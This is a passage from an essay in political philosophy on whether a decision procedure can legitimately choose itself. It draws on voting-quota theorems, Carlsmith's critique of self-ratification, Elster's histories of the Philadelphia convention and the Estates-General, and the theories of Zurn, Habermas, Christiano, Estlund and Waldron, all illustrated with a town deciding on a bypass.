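Majority rule fails here because the voters differ in how likely they are to support change. If everyone has the same probability of supporting it, and their number is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable quota, even if everyone is almost certain to oppose every proposal. Even a group this cautious doesn't want a higher quota, because whenever a proposal divides them, each member is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller one, and so wants the larger side to win.

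Other groups have no self-stable quota. In Barbera and Jackson's example with five voters, voters 1, 2 and 3 each support change with probability 1/2, voter 4 with probability 3/8 and voter 5 with probability 3/16. The best quota is 2 for each of the first three, 3 for voter 4 and 4 for voter 5.

Everyone wants to raise a quota of 1 and lower a quota of 5. At a quota of 4, voters 1 to 4 have enough votes to lower it to 3. At 3, voters 1 to 3 have enough to lower it to 2. At 2, voters 4 and 5 have enough to raise it back to 3. (The 2003 working paper names voters 3 and 4 at this last step, but by its own figures voter 3 wants a quota of 2.) The group could alternate between 2 and 3 at every meeting, with each change valid under the rule in force at the time.

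Barbera and Jackson show that if a society has no self-stable quota, swapping each voter's probabilities of supporting and opposing change produces a society that has one. In that sense, fewer than half of possible societies lack a self-stable quota. Societies with only two types of voter always have one, and other groups can avoid the problem by banning quotas below a simple majority.

The opposite problem is too many self-stable quotas. In a group of sixteen voters, five cautious and eleven reformers, with the same probabilities as in the group of ten, the cautious voters' best quota is 14 and the reformers' is 6. The reformers have enough votes to lower any quota between 7 and 11 inclusive, including majority rule, which is 9. They are happy with 6, and the five cautious voters are too few to raise it. At 12, 13 or 14, the reformers are too few to lower the quota, and the cautious voters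 cannot raise it alone. The self-stable quotas are therefore 6, 12, 13 and 14.

These sixteen people would keep a quota of 6, the reformers' favourite, or 14, the cautious voters' favourite, depending only on which one they started with. The regress of authority was about this dependence on the starting rule.

### A separate rule for amendments

Many constitutions use one rule for ordinary business and a more demanding one for amendments. Barbera and Jackson prove that with two rules every society has a self-stable arrangement. Majority rule for ordinary business, with unanimity needed to change it, always works. Whatever the voters think of a proposal, majority rule puts as many of them as possible on the winning side, so it gives the group the highest total satisfaction. No other quota can be better for everyone, so somebody will veto any change. A group can also use the favourite quota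 of its median voter, in which case requiring a simple majority to change it is enough to keep it in place.

More familiar combinations can fail. If the sixteen voters decide by majority rule but can amend that rule by a two-thirds vote, an amendment needs eleven votes, so the eleven reformers can lower the quota below a majority.

California's two-thirds requirement for school bonds was even less stable, because half the voters could change it, as they did with Proposition 39. Barbera and Jackson call such an arrangement inherently unstable. Half the voters can also change the new 55% threshold, so it will last only while no other threshold has that much support.

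The draft constitution of the European Union let the European Council introduce qualified majority voting in areas where ministers had to act unanimously, but only by a unanimous decision. A unanimity rule that can only be changed unanimously can last for a long time even if most members dislike it.

With a separate amendment rule, the procedure no longer chooses itself. Majority rule now survives because unanimity protects it, and the sceptic can ask who chose unanimity. The group could answer that unanimity also governs its own replacement, so it stays in force as long as one person wants to keep it. In the town, one satisfied resident could then hold the other ninety-nine to a rule they hated. Barbera and Jackson say they aim to explain which constitutions last, not which are better.

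### Whether choosing itself makes a procedure legitimate

Suppose a resident complains that Ann has no right to decide for the whole town. Saying that Ann has decided she should doesn't answer the complaint. Majority rule has more support if 65 of the 100 residents vote for it, but mainly because 65 people want it. They would still want it if somebody had counted their votes under a two-thirds rule, or had simply asked them. Using majority rule to count the votes adds very little, especially for the 35 who doubted that a majority should decide.

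The theorems also don't account for framing. They assume that each voter has one fixed ranking of outcomes, which determines their ranking of rules. The residents whose choice between the panel and the forum depended on the question have no single ranking of procedures that a model could use. People may also care about a procedure for its own sake. Koray and Slinko mention that some voters might object to dictatorship on ethical grounds even when they would benefit from it.

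A deliberation procedure is also supposed to change people's minds, which a voting rule in these models cannot do. The relevant fixed point for deliberation is a *self-ratifying procedure*, one that people endorse after going through it, and this is much easier to find.

Suppose the town uses the expert panel (E) and then asks its 100 residents whether they endorse it, and 70 say yes. If the town had used the open forum (O) instead, 70 would have endorsed the forum. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.) Both procedures ratify themselves, so the town can't use self-ratification to choose between them. Two groups of 70 out of 100 overlap by at least 40, so at least 40 residents would endorse whichever procedure they had been through.

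The two results may be compatible. If the residents were asked only whether the procedure was acceptable, they may think that both are, and the town has two reasonable options. But if they were asked which procedure is better, 70 would prefer the panel in one case and 70 would prefer the forum in the other, so the organiser could get either answer by choosing which to run first. That would matter most if the panel and the forum also reached different conclusions about the bypass.

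It is also unclear why the residents approve, since at least two reasons could produce a count of 70 endorsements. People who have questioned experts for a weekend may have learned that experts are more open to correction than they had assumed, which is a good reason to think better of panels. They may also approve because they want to think the weekend they gave up was well spent.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith makes a more general objection: "Self-ratification is too cheap". A procedure that leaves someone with certain values has taught them to pursue what they now think is worth pursuing, so they have a reason to be glad they went through it. This holds for a very wide range of procedures and values.

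Carlsmith's example is a person brainwashed into caring only about making as many paperclips as possible. The brainwasher could probably arrange for the victim to look back on the process as "seeing the light", and the victim would then sincerely endorse it. Carlsmith objects that so many procedures would win the approval of the people who went through them that the test does almost nothing to settle what a person's values are. He adds that the values that pass the test may have little to do with what the person cares about now.

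The same thing can happen in milder forms in group deliberation. An organiser could end each session of the expert panel with a talk on how ignorant the public is, or praise the participants for being unusually thoughtful. Either might raise the number who endorse the panel without making it better at deciding about a bypass. No one could tell from a survey taken immediately afterwards whether the organiser had acted honestly.

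Self-choice is nearly impossible in Koray's theorem and too easy in Carlsmith's account because the two describe different situations. Koray's voters have fixed preferences, and the rule must choose itself whatever those preferences are and whatever other rules are available. A deliberation procedure only needs the approval of people it has already influenced, who are usually offered no alternative.

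The best reply to Carlsmith is that the test can still rule procedures out. Koray and Slinko describe a rule that does not choose itself as one that "rejects itself according to its own rationale". If only 20 residents endorsed the panel after taking part in it, the organiser could hardly keep defending it as the residents' own procedure. The critics would know the panel from experience, and its influence on them would, if anything, have made them more likely to approve of it, so their refusal to endorse it would count against it.

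How much a failure counts depends on the test. Every neutral and unanimous rule that isn't a dictatorship fails Koray's test for some preferences and some menu, but that is a poor reason to reject majority rule in a town where those preferences never occur. Failing with the town's actual residents is more serious, though even that may have an innocent explanation. Residents who wanted the bypass may condemn the panel because it advised against building one, and a panel that told everyone an unwelcome truth about the traffic could be unpopular for doing its job well. The organiser would have to find out whether people who liked the result also disapproved of the panel.

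Approval of a procedure is harder to dismiss as a product of that procedure when it comes from people who haven't been through it. Suppose 60 residents said after the forum that they would also accept the panel. The panel had no chance to influence them, so their approval supports it in a way that the panel's own 70 endorsements do not. If only 20 residents said after the panel that they would accept the forum, that would be weaker evidence against the forum, because the panel may have lowered their opinion of it.

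## Starting from an unchosen convention and correcting it later

Every group that has voted on its rules began with a rule it had not voted on, such as a show of hands. On one view, the regress stops at that rule, and this is acceptable as long as the group can correct the rule later. Defenders of this view have to show that a rule can work without approval, which is fairly easy, and that it can be legitimate without approval, which is much harder.

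### How a rule works without approval

A *convention* is a shared rule that people follow because others follow it, whether or not anyone chose it. The best-known account is in the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, but either side would do. French drivers keep to the right because they expect others to, and each would switch to the left if everyone else did.

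Lewis faced a regress too. People can't have agreed on the meanings of the first words, because they would have needed a language to agree in. He answered that they didn't need an agreement, as long as each person expected the others to carry on as before and wanted to do the same.

The town with the bypass could settle on a procedure that nobody authorised. Suppose half the residents prefer panels and half prefer forums, but all of them would rather have one working procedure than two rival ones. In invented figures, each resident gets 3 points if everyone uses their favourite, 2 if everyone uses the other, and 0 if they hold out alone. If the town has always held forums, a resident who prefers panels gets 2 points by turning up to the forum and 0 by waiting for a panel that nobody else attends. So they turn up, and the town keeps holding forums. If the town had always held panels, residents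 who prefer forums would have turned up to those for the same reason.

The political theorist Russell Hardin applied this idea to constitutions. He argued that a constitution is not a contract, because a contract needs an outside authority to enforce it, and a constitution sets up such authorities. A constitution that solves a coordination problem largely enforces itself, since anyone who ignores it ends up acting alone.

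The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described something similar in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In Britain, a council's by-law is valid because a statute lets councils make by-laws, and the statute is valid because Parliament passed it. Courts treat what Parliament passes as law, but no further law makes them do so. Hart called this ultimate test of legal validity the *rule of recognition*. It exists because officials use it and criticise one another for departing from it. He thought asking whether the rule itself was valid was like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris was the correct length.

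Even a country with a written constitution depends on unwritten rules. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, the political theorist Elster (1995) gives the example of the US Federal Reserve's independence. The Constitution does not mention it, but he thinks any president or Congress that interfered would suffer serious political damage. He adds that how such conventions emerge is still poorly understood.

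P5, the procedure nobody approved, therefore does not need a P6 to work. Nobody put a question to the group to start P5, so nobody framed one. But the sceptic asked whether P5 was legitimate, and a rule can work well without being legitimate.

### One colony, one vote

*Constitutional Bootstrapping in Philadelphia and Paris* (Elster, 1993) pairs two assemblies that had to create their own authority as they went along. "Bootstrapping" alludes to the impossible feat of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

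The American case starts in 1774, when delegates from the colonies met in the First Continental Congress and had to settle how to vote. Elster (2009) describes the options in *Nested Majorities*. The delegates could have had one vote each, but nobody had fixed how many delegates each colony should send, and larger colonies had not always sent more. Giving larger colonies more votes would have required figures the delegates did not have. They would also have had to decide whether size meant population or wealth, and whether to count slaves and Indians.

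That left one vote per colony, which Elster calls "the obvious focal point", meaning the option that people expect one another to settle on. The delegates agreed that it should not set a precedent, but it did. Each state still had one vote in Congress under the Articles of Confederation of 1781, the first constitution of the United States. The 1787 Philadelphia convention, which met to revise the Articles, also gave each state one vote.

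Some of the Pennsylvanians wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote from the start. The Virginians feared a damaging quarrel and thought the small states would be easier to persuade later, so they talked the Pennsylvanians out of it. Delaware's delegates had instructions to leave if the new constitution changed the voting rule. When the convention debated the Senate, William Paterson of New Jersey asked why, if proportional representation was right, the convention did not use it for its own votes.

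The small states won equal representation in the Senate, along with a clause that no state can lose it without its own consent. Elster traces this result to 1774, partly through the precedent and partly because an equal vote gave the small states more bargaining power. A stopgap that delegates adopted because they lacked population figures therefore still affects which laws the United States passes.

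### Nine states instead of thirteen

The Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, so any one state should have been able to block a change to that rule, but the framers in Philadelphia ignored the requirement.

Congress had told the delegates to the 1787 Philadelphia convention to propose changes to the Articles of Confederation, but they wrote a new constitution, sent it to state conventions rather than to the state legislatures, and decided that nine ratifications would be enough. Elster comments that "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint." He also asks why an assembly should respect the instructions of a regime whose flaws are the reason for calling the assembly.

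James Madison defended the change in *The Federalist*, arguing that requiring unanimity would let one stubborn state block everything and that opponents of the constitution had hardly pressed the objection. Zurn points out that neither argument rebuts the charge that the procedure was illegal.

Nobody had authorised the number nine for this purpose either, but it was familiar, because important measures in Congress already needed the votes of nine states. The constitution would take effect only among the states that ratified it, so nine states could not impose it on the other four, though they could leave them outside. The new rule worked because enough people acted on it, and after the ninth ratification each remaining state had to choose between joining and standing alone, like the resident who prefers panels in a town that holds forums.

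### By order or by head

In Paris two years later, there was no settled custom to follow. Louis XVI had summoned the Estates-General, an assembly of the clergy, the nobility and the Third Estate, which represented everyone else. It had not met since 1614, and its rules had never been clear.

The king gave the Third Estate as many deputies as the other two orders combined. In round numbers, the Third Estate had 600, and the clergy and the nobility had 300 each. If the deputies voted by order, each order would cast one vote, decided by a majority of its members, so the clergy and the nobility together could outvote the Third Estate. In the extreme case, 151 nobles and 151 clergymen could carry a proposal that the other 898 deputies opposed. If the deputies voted by head, the Third Estate would need only a few allies from the other orders to win.

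The deputies could not settle this with a vote, because they would first have had to agree how to count it. The two privileged orders wanted voting by order and would have won a vote counted that way, while the Third Estate would have won a vote counted by head, as long as it found the few allies it needed, and so secured voting by head. Agreeing to a vote under the other side's rule therefore meant giving up.

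People disagreed about whether voting by order allowed two orders to overrule the third. Elster cites the historian Georges Lefebvre, who says that most nobles wanted a majority of the orders to decide. But some feared that the clergy would side with the Third Estate, so they claimed a veto for each order. They could have appealed to a maxim, first recorded in 1355, that two estates cannot bind a third.

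The dispute ended without an agreed vote. After weeks of deadlock, the Third Estate declared itself the National Assembly in June 1789. Parish priests, who made up most of the clergy's deputies, began to join it, and by the end of the month nobles had joined too and the deputies were voting by head. Many deputies' constituents had instructed them to insist on voting by order, but the assembly ignored these instructions. Elster remarks elsewhere that constituent assemblies "believe themselves to be omnipotent once they come into being".

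A rule already in use can also be challenged. In the Estates-General of 1614, the Third Estate decided early on, by a majority of its deputies, that each of the twelve provinces would have one vote. In December, ten provinces backed an article supporting the king against the pope. The article came up again a month later, when the provinces would probably have voted it down. A deputy from Picardy then protested that provinces with three or four deputies counted for as much as provinces with thirty or forty districts. He asked the assembly to decide to vote by district but, as Elster notes, did not say how it should make that decision.

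Elster suggests one reason why equal votes held in Philadelphia but caused trouble in the Estates-General of 1614. Americans felt loyalty to their states, so even delegates from large states could see that the small states' demand was not just self-serving. The French provinces were military and administrative units that inspired no such loyalty. On this explanation, some starting rules outlast others for reasons other than anyone's approval.

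### The advantage of writing the first rules

The history explains why the regress stopped but doesn't justify where it stopped. In the town that holds forums out of old habit, residents who like forums get 3 points every year and residents who like panels get 2. Those who like panels keep turning up, but this doesn't show that they approve, since staying at home would get them 0.

People who write the first rules can also deliberately write them in their own favor. Elster studied the constitutions that Eastern European countries adopted after 1989, mostly written by their sitting parliaments. The new parliaments had the same number of chambers as the assemblies that created them, two in Poland and Romania and one in Hungary, Slovakia and Bulgaria. The only exception was the Czech Republic, where a single-chamber assembly added a senate so that it could offer seats to federal deputies in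 return for their votes to dissolve Czechoslovakia. The Czech deputies also gave themselves such strong immunity from prosecution that, in Elster's words, they "used the constitution to get rid of traffic penalties".

Elster attributes the pattern to institutions' interest in preserving themselves. The drafters may also have copied the kind of parliament they knew. Either way, the initial arrangement predicted the final one well.

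Yet drafters don't fully control what others later do with their words. Elster suspects that the townsmen who appealed to the maxim of 1355 wanted protection from the clergy and the nobility, and phrased it generally only to make their self-interest look impartial. The historian Georges Picot thought that all three estates had agreed to protect one another. Whoever was right, the general wording let the clergy use the maxim too, as they did in 1576.

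### Correcting the rules afterwards

Defenders of unchosen beginnings reply that a bad first rule need not last. Some mistakes are easy to correct. By 1784, the American Congress had found a flaw in voting by state. Many states sent only two delegates, to save money, and if the two disagreed, their state's vote was lost. If all thirteen states sent two, five delegates from different states could block a measure that needed nine states, each by voting against his colleague. Nobody had designed this veto, and Congress explained the arithmetic to the state legislatures and urged them to send at least three delegates each. Small and large states could both recognise the mistake, and correcting it did not require changing the rule that each state had one vote.

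The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposes a more ambitious kind of correction in an essay that Zurn quotes, written in reply to Michelman's regress. Habermas accepts that democracy and the rule of law each presuppose the other, so no founding can fully achieve both at once. But founders can try to realise both and set up institutions that let later generations find and repair the failures. In Zurn's reading, a founding that does this is legitimate from the start.

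Habermas calls a democratic constitution a "tradition-building project with a clearly marked beginning in time". A country escapes Michelman's circle only if people can understand its history "in the long run as a self-correcting learning process". He allows for interruptions and relapses, but changes count as learning only if they bring the country closer to its ideals and people make them in response to earlier failures.

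Habermas also expects later citizens to see themselves as continuing the founders' project, but Zurn rejects this. An American might reasonably deny sharing a project with founders who excluded so many people from citizenship. An amendment that adds something democracy requires but the original document lacks is an improvement whether or not anyone can trace it back to the founders. Zurn also argues that, on Habermas's version, colonial India or apartheid South Africa could never have led to a legitimate democracy, because nobody could credit their rulers with trying to create one. Zurn thinks tainted origins like these have sometimes led to legitimate systems.

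### Legitimacy as a matter of degree

Zurn argues that the regress depends on a mistake about what kind of property legitimacy is. The sceptic treats legitimacy like the validity of a law. A statute is either valid or invalid, depending on whether it meets certain conditions. It becomes valid at a particular moment, so a lawyer can check its validity by looking into its history. Validity can also be fully achieved, like a goal in field hockey. Zurn calls this view of legitimacy a *threshold* conception.

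He proposes that legitimacy is a *regulative ideal*, a standard that people can approach but never completely reach. He models it on moral autonomy, in roughly Kant's sense of governing one's will by reason. Autonomy comes in degrees, and no list of conditions settles whether a person has it. Other people judge it by how a person behaves over time and in varied conditions, not by a single act. It also can't be acquired by luck, unlike legal validity, which a law can gain through a clerk's error.

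Applying thresholds to whole political systems gives odd results. Suppose a state is legitimate only if no more than 5% of its criminal convictions each year are unjust. A single DNA test that clears a prisoner could push the figure above 5%, and citizens would suddenly lose their duty to obey the state.

If legitimacy comes in degrees, the sceptic's fourth step is too strong. Approval given under a poor procedure can confer some legitimacy, and the group can use it to improve the next procedure. Zurn imagines people founding a state in stages. They agree unanimously to form a community, then agree on rules for making decisions, then use those rules to create an authority, and then give it a constitution. None of these stages is fully authorised when it happens, but each improves the conditions for the next.

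However, saying that legitimacy comes in degrees is not enough. If a procedure could get legitimacy only from the one used to approve it, P5 would still have none to pass on. Legitimacy must also come from somewhere else, and for Zurn it comes from how the system performs. On his account, who the founders were and how they acted matter only so far as they affected the system that resulted.

Zurn calls his view *developmentalism*. He judges a system by how close it comes to the ideals of constitutional democracy, whether it has learned from past failures, and whether its institutions give reason to expect more learning. The last two tests make it harder to excuse a bad regime. Without them, a despot's defender could say that the despotism also approximates democracy, only less closely.

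The results can favour systems that began badly. Two American military lawyers wrote most of Japan's constitution in 1946, and it then supported about sixty years of decent democratic practice. For Zurn, its origin does not make it illegitimate. Such judgements can also prove wrong. He says an observer might have had good reason to be hopeful about Russia after its 1996 presidential election, but the elections of 2007 and 2008 would then have shown that hope to be mistaken.

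His example of American slavery is less convincing, because the American political system does not seem very good at learning. Zurn describes abolition as self-correcting learning through political processes, but the system needed a civil war to correct its worst failure. It may also have needed another breach of its own rules, since he reports that the amendments of that period were arguably illegal, although scholars dispute this.

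Zurn writes that his reply leaves the paradoxes "not so much solved, then, as rendered benign". He also says developmentalism works with any set of political ideals. A libertarian could therefore see a growing welfare state as decline where a social democrat sees learning, and the developmental tests would not settle which of them was right.

### Judges whom the rules have shaped

Even people who share the same ideals may be poor judges of the rules they grew up with. Michelman hoped that citizens would come to accept the principles of constitutional democracy, "perhaps over generations". Zurn gives the example of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 US Supreme Court ruling against school segregation. The decision was controversial at the time, but almost all citizens who grew up afterwards have come to regard it as correct. Zurn takes this as a sign that a country can move towards agreement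 over time.

But many people who grew up under segregation had learned to regard it as normal too. When people agree with something because they were brought up with it, we can't tell from their agreement alone whether they learned something or just got used to it. The same problem arises when a panel's members endorse it afterwards, except that a constitution can shape people's views over a lifetime instead of a weekend.

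The worry can be overstated, because a system does not shape everyone into approving of it. The families who brought the *Brown* case had grown up under the rules they challenged, but they could see what was wrong with segregated schools because their own children had to attend them. They also had a court to go to, which the slaves of 1788 did not. A right to revise the rules therefore matters most if the people disadvantaged by the rules can use it.

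Suppose instead that the town has always held its forum on Tuesday evenings, when 30 of the 100 residents are at work. Every year, the forum votes on whether to keep this arrangement, and the 70 who attend keep it by 45 to 25. If the other 30 had been able to vote and had all opposed it, it would have lost by 55 to 45. The town reviews its rule every year, but the rule limits who can take part in the review. To avoid this, the town would have to open the review to everyone the rule affects, including those it keeps out of ordinary meetings.

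The right would also have to cover every rule, including the one for making revisions. The Senate clause fails this test because a state that benefits from its equal vote can refuse to give it up. In Philadelphia, the Virginians had expected to persuade the small states to give up their equal vote later, but the clause gave each small state a veto over that correction.

Reviews need fixed dates as well, because people can't abandon a convention one at a time. A driver who thinks the left is safer can't start driving there while everyone else drives on the right. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right in 1967 by having everyone switch on the same day. If a town waits for people to stop following a bad rule before reviewing it, it may wait forever, since each person has a reason to follow the rule as long as the others do. Fixed dates also keep a group from changing its rule back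 and forth at every meeting.

People who have only known one procedure also need some experience of another. The residents could try a panel for a few small decisions before they review the forum, or look at towns that already use panels. Zurn would welcome such comparisons, since he judges a proposed reform by whether it would bring the country closer to its ideals, even if it comes from abroad.

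A town with all these rights would still need someone to word the question at each review. A slanted question would do less damage, because residents could reverse the result at the next review. But some decisions can't be undone at a later review. If a bad procedure leads the town to build the bypass, changing the procedure five years later will not remove the road.

### Deciding where to stop

One could also simply decide where the regress ends. A single person might do this by choosing which of several possible selves to follow, each better informed after reflecting in a different way and none with a stronger claim than the others. On one view, they may choose from their present point of view because it is the only one they can actually take. But people usually turn to a better-informed version of themselves because they don't fully trust their present judgement, and this view relies on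 that judgement to make the choice. They can at least change their mind later, and they have not imposed the choice on anyone else.

In a group, somebody has to make the decision for the others. The Third Estate did something like this in January 1615, when it voted by province despite Picardy's protest. The deputy whose journal records the debate does not say how the assembly decided to vote this way. Afterwards, about 120 deputies complained that a minority had decided the matter, and they won a compromise.

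## Standards for procedures that do not depend on a vote

A forum held on Tuesday evenings shuts out the 30 residents who work then. That is unfair to them, and it would be just as unfair if the town had never voted, 45 to 25, to keep it. Some philosophers conclude that the sceptic's argument goes wrong at step 1. On their view, a procedure is legitimate if it meets standards such as equality, inclusion and freedom from coercion, which hold whether or not anyone has endorsed them. Nobody has to vote on these standards, so nobody has to word a ballot or authorise an earlier procedure.

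Endorsement can still be evidence that a procedure is good. If 90 of the 100 residents accept a format after trying it, it probably doesn't silence many of them, though people can learn to approve of a bad procedure by going through it. Endorsement can also be a further requirement. Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, argues that deliberative democracy has two independent aims, which are to reach just decisions and to win the reasoned assent of the people who must obey them. She connects the two by requiring citizens to justify decisions to one another. Neither correctness nor agreement is enough unless people can see good reasons to think the decision is correct.

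Anyone who takes this view has to explain where the standards come from, if not from a vote.

### What people presuppose when they argue

Habermas found the standards in the practice of argument. Someone who offers reasons instead of a bribe or a threat is inviting the listener to judge those reasons. In a 1983 essay on what he called discourse ethics, Habermas argued that such a person has already accepted certain rules. Anyone able to speak and act may take part. Everyone may make or question any claim and express their wishes and needs. Nobody may use coercion to stop others from doing so.

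People who deny these rules while arguing commit what he called a performative self-contradiction, in which what they say conflicts with what they must assume in order to say it. Suppose a councillor says, "We convinced ourselves that the bypass was right by keeping everyone who lives along the route out of the room." The sentence is logically consistent, but "convinced" is the wrong word, because the council only avoided hearing the objections.

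The sceptic has the same problem, because the four-step argument is addressed to people who are free to answer it. Denying that they may answer would undermine the argument. A group also could not adopt the rules of argument by first discussing them, since that discussion would already rely on them. If Habermas is right, the regress stops at these rules, which people use whenever they ask for a justification.

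Someone could avoid the contradiction by refusing to argue. Habermas replied that nobody can keep this up for long, because living with other people involves giving and asking for reasons. A more serious difficulty is that the rules of argument don't determine who should decide. A council could follow them perfectly when discussing the bypass with residents, then make the decision by itself. Habermas's colleague Karl-Otto Apel thought the rules of argument could provide an "ultimate justification" for a moral principle, but Habermas claimed less for them.

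Critics have also complained that Habermas's idealised theory ignores imbalances of power, as NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026) mentions. A resident may say nothing at the forum because her landlord is sitting opposite, although nobody has threatened her. Habermas could answer that his rules explain what is wrong with that forum, but they don't help an organiser much in fixing it.

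### Equal standing that everyone can see

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the American philosopher Thomas Christiano starts from the fact that people who have to live together differ in their circumstances, disagree about justice, and have fallible and biased judgement. They tend to understand their own lives best, and so to mistake what suits them for what is fair. If one group imposes its idea of equal treatment on everyone else, the others have reason to suspect that the idea favours that group, even if its members are sincere.

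Christiano concludes that people have an interest in being able to *see* that they are treated as equals. He calls this public equality. The residents may never agree on whether a bypass treats everyone fairly, but they can all see whether each of them had an equal say in the decision. This reason for an equal say holds whether or not anyone voted for it.

The same principle limits what a majority may do. According to Ten's *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, Christiano derives from it the democratic process, liberal rights such as freedom of conscience and expression, and a guaranteed economic minimum. Christiano says in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* that the principle also explains where democratic authority ends, because it supports both democracy and liberal rights. If 70 residents voted to ban the other 30 from criticising the bypass, they could not defend the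 ban by saying that everyone had an equal vote, since the ban would violate the equality that gave the vote its authority.

A post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) objects that people can have equal moral rights without having equally good political judgement, and that saying so is not unjust. It argues that if everyone is biased, we should compare democracy with rule by the knowledgeable and choose whichever works better. But Christiano's argument doesn't require everyone to be equally wise. Somebody would have to decide what "works better" means, and the residents who lost their votes would have good reason to wonder whether that person's bias had affected the result. His argument would be weaker if there were a test of political judgement that people on all sides could trust.

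### Justifications that qualified people can accept

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) also rejects the step from knowledge to power, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". A traffic engineer may know better than anyone whether to build the bypass, but that doesn't give her the right to decide. Estlund distinguishes authority from legitimacy. Authority is the moral power to create a duty to obey by giving commands. A state has legitimacy when the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. He argues that a use of political power is legitimate only if it has a justification acceptable to all *qualified* points of view.

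A view can qualify without being true, but some views are too unreasonable to qualify. A racist's objection to equal voting rights, for example, doesn't defeat the case for those rights. Estlund deliberately leaves the full list of qualifications open.

Estlund holds that a false view can defeat a true justification. He imagines that Christianity is true and that somebody argues for compulsory Bible study from two premises. The first is that Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance, and the second is that the state should enforce the teaching of such truths in public schools. Non-Christians reject the first premise, but by assumption they are wrong. Estlund replies that the second premise may still be false. If it is wrong to coerce people on grounds they can reasonably reject, then a truth's importance is not enough to justify enforcing it.

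This requirement avoids step 2 of the sceptic's argument because it is about what people *could* accept. Nobody collects their answers, so no organiser can influence the answers through the wording. Estlund presents the requirement only as a necessary condition, so actual endorsement could also be necessary. He notes that a person's refusal of sexual contact is decisive even if their reasons are bad. Hardly any law would be legitimate if people's actual objections to laws had the same force, but he doesn't try to settle whether they do.

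Estlund also thinks that procedures should tend to produce good decisions. If only fairness mattered, a town could decide everything by tossing a coin, which treats residents equally by giving none of them any influence over the result. He therefore defends democracy as the most reliable method among those with an acceptable justification. The requirement of an acceptable justification excludes John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. According to *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* (Lister, 2010), Estlund accepts that education improves political judgement, other things being equal. But other things may not be equal, because educated people are not a random sample and may share biases that cancel out the benefit.

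It is hard to say what makes a decision good if reasonable people disagree about that too. Biale and Liveriero (2017), in *A multidimensional account of democratic legitimacy*, argue that Estlund may end up defining good decisions as those that reasonable people accept. He would then have no test of quality separate from the acceptability requirement. They also object to treating agreement on the right answer as the ideal, because they think citizens exercise their political agency partly by disagreeing.

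### Fixed standards and revisable rules

Rummens (2007), in *Democratic Deliberation as the Open-Ended Construction of Justice*, explains why even a wise official could not apply an independent standard without actual deliberation. His standard is that a just law recognises both every citizen's private autonomy (their freedom to live their own life) and their public autonomy (their share in making the law). Applying it requires knowledge of people's particular needs, and each person has privileged access to their own. An official might not know that a narrow pavement keeps a resident in a wheelchair indoors, so that resident has to be part of the discussion.

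Rummens adds that the rules of deliberation describe an ideal that no real discussion fully meets, and that people must interpret them. People can therefore revise the rules as they learn more or as their preferences change, while still judging the results by whether they respect everyone's autonomy. For example, a town might first think that inclusion means letting anyone attend its meetings, and later decide that it also means providing childcare. A parent could complain about being left out even if the town had never voted for inclusion.

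Scholars disagree about whether Habermas's theory contains a substantive standard like this. Estlund reads him as allowing only standards internal to the political process. Trejo Mathys rejects that reading and calls some of Estlund's quotations misleadingly selective.

### What the standards settle about the bypass

Each of these accounts would exclude some ways of deciding about the bypass. The Tuesday forum fails because it leaves out people whom the decision will affect. A forum at which the construction firm's manager notes how his employees speak fails because it pressures them. A panel that gives graduates extra votes fails Estlund's requirement, and it also fails Christiano's because it publicly ranks some residents below others. The people in the next village, who have no say, could complain too.

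The standards also rule out some ballot questions. One example is "Should informed people decide, or whoever shouts loudest?", which misdescribes the forum. Another is any question that only lawyers could understand, because it would in effect exclude most residents.

The two original questions are harder to reject. Asking which procedure gives better-informed decisions, or which gives everyone a say, involves no falsehood or threat and leaves nobody out. One could object that each question mentions only one consideration. Under Habermas's rules, residents must at least be free to raise the other, so the organiser might have to allow a discussion first or put both considerations on the ballot. Even then, it would be unclear which should come first and how much weight each deserves. The standards rule out the crudest frames but do not identify a single neutral wording.

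Whether the panel (E) and the forum (O) pass depends on how they are set up. Suppose the panel has twelve members, drawn by lot from all 100 residents. Each resident then has an equal 12% chance of a seat, but if the panel makes the final decision, the other 88 have no vote on the bypass. Someone who thinks public equality requires an equal vote would object, while someone who thinks an equal chance is enough would not. If the panel only advises and all 100 then vote, that objection no longer applies. A forum held at an accessible time and followed by the same vote would also pass.

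The forum and the panel can both meet these standards, so the standards alone don't settle which to use. Inclusion seems to favour the forum and good information the panel, and the standards don't rank inclusion and good information against each other. Estlund's preference for the most reliable acceptable procedure could help decide between them if panels had a clearly better record, but only on the factual questions.

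The organiser could now let the residents choose between E and O. This vote matters less than the one the sceptic attacked, because either result gives the town a procedure that treats its members acceptably. But if the panel and the forum would reach different conclusions about the bypass, the wording of the ballot could still determine whether the town builds it.

### Disagreement about the standards

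The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises a general difficulty for independent standards in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). People need procedures because they have to act together while disagreeing, but they disagree about rights and justice as well as ordinary policy. If two residents disagree about whether a panel drawn by lot is equal enough, telling them to apply the standard of equality won't settle the dispute. Somebody has to decide which interpretation the town will follow, and the sceptic can ask who authorised that person.

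Giving the job to a court doesn't remove the problem, because judges also disagree about rights and settle their disagreements by majority vote. Waldron asks why a vote among a few judges should override a vote among citizens or their representatives. He defends majority voting as a way to respect people who disagree, because it gives each person's view equal weight.

That defence also relies on an independent standard. If majority voting is right because it respects people equally, equal respect matters before anyone votes on it. Disagreement about a standard doesn't show that it is false. Some people in the nineteenth century sincerely believed that women should not vote, and they were wrong. Waldron can accept both points, because his objection is mainly about who has the authority to apply the standards, not about whether any standards are correct.

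Christiano offers a more direct answer, since he designed public equality for people who disagree about justice. They may find it easier to agree that each of them had one vote than that the result was fair. But his answer works best for clear cases, such as denying some residents a vote, and helps less with the panel of twelve, where people disagree about what an equal say means. Defenders of independent standards therefore have to choose between standards vague enough for nearly everyone to accept, which exclude only a few obvious abuses, and more precise ones, which lead to disputes that somebody has to settle.

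### Whether an acceptability requirement passes its own test

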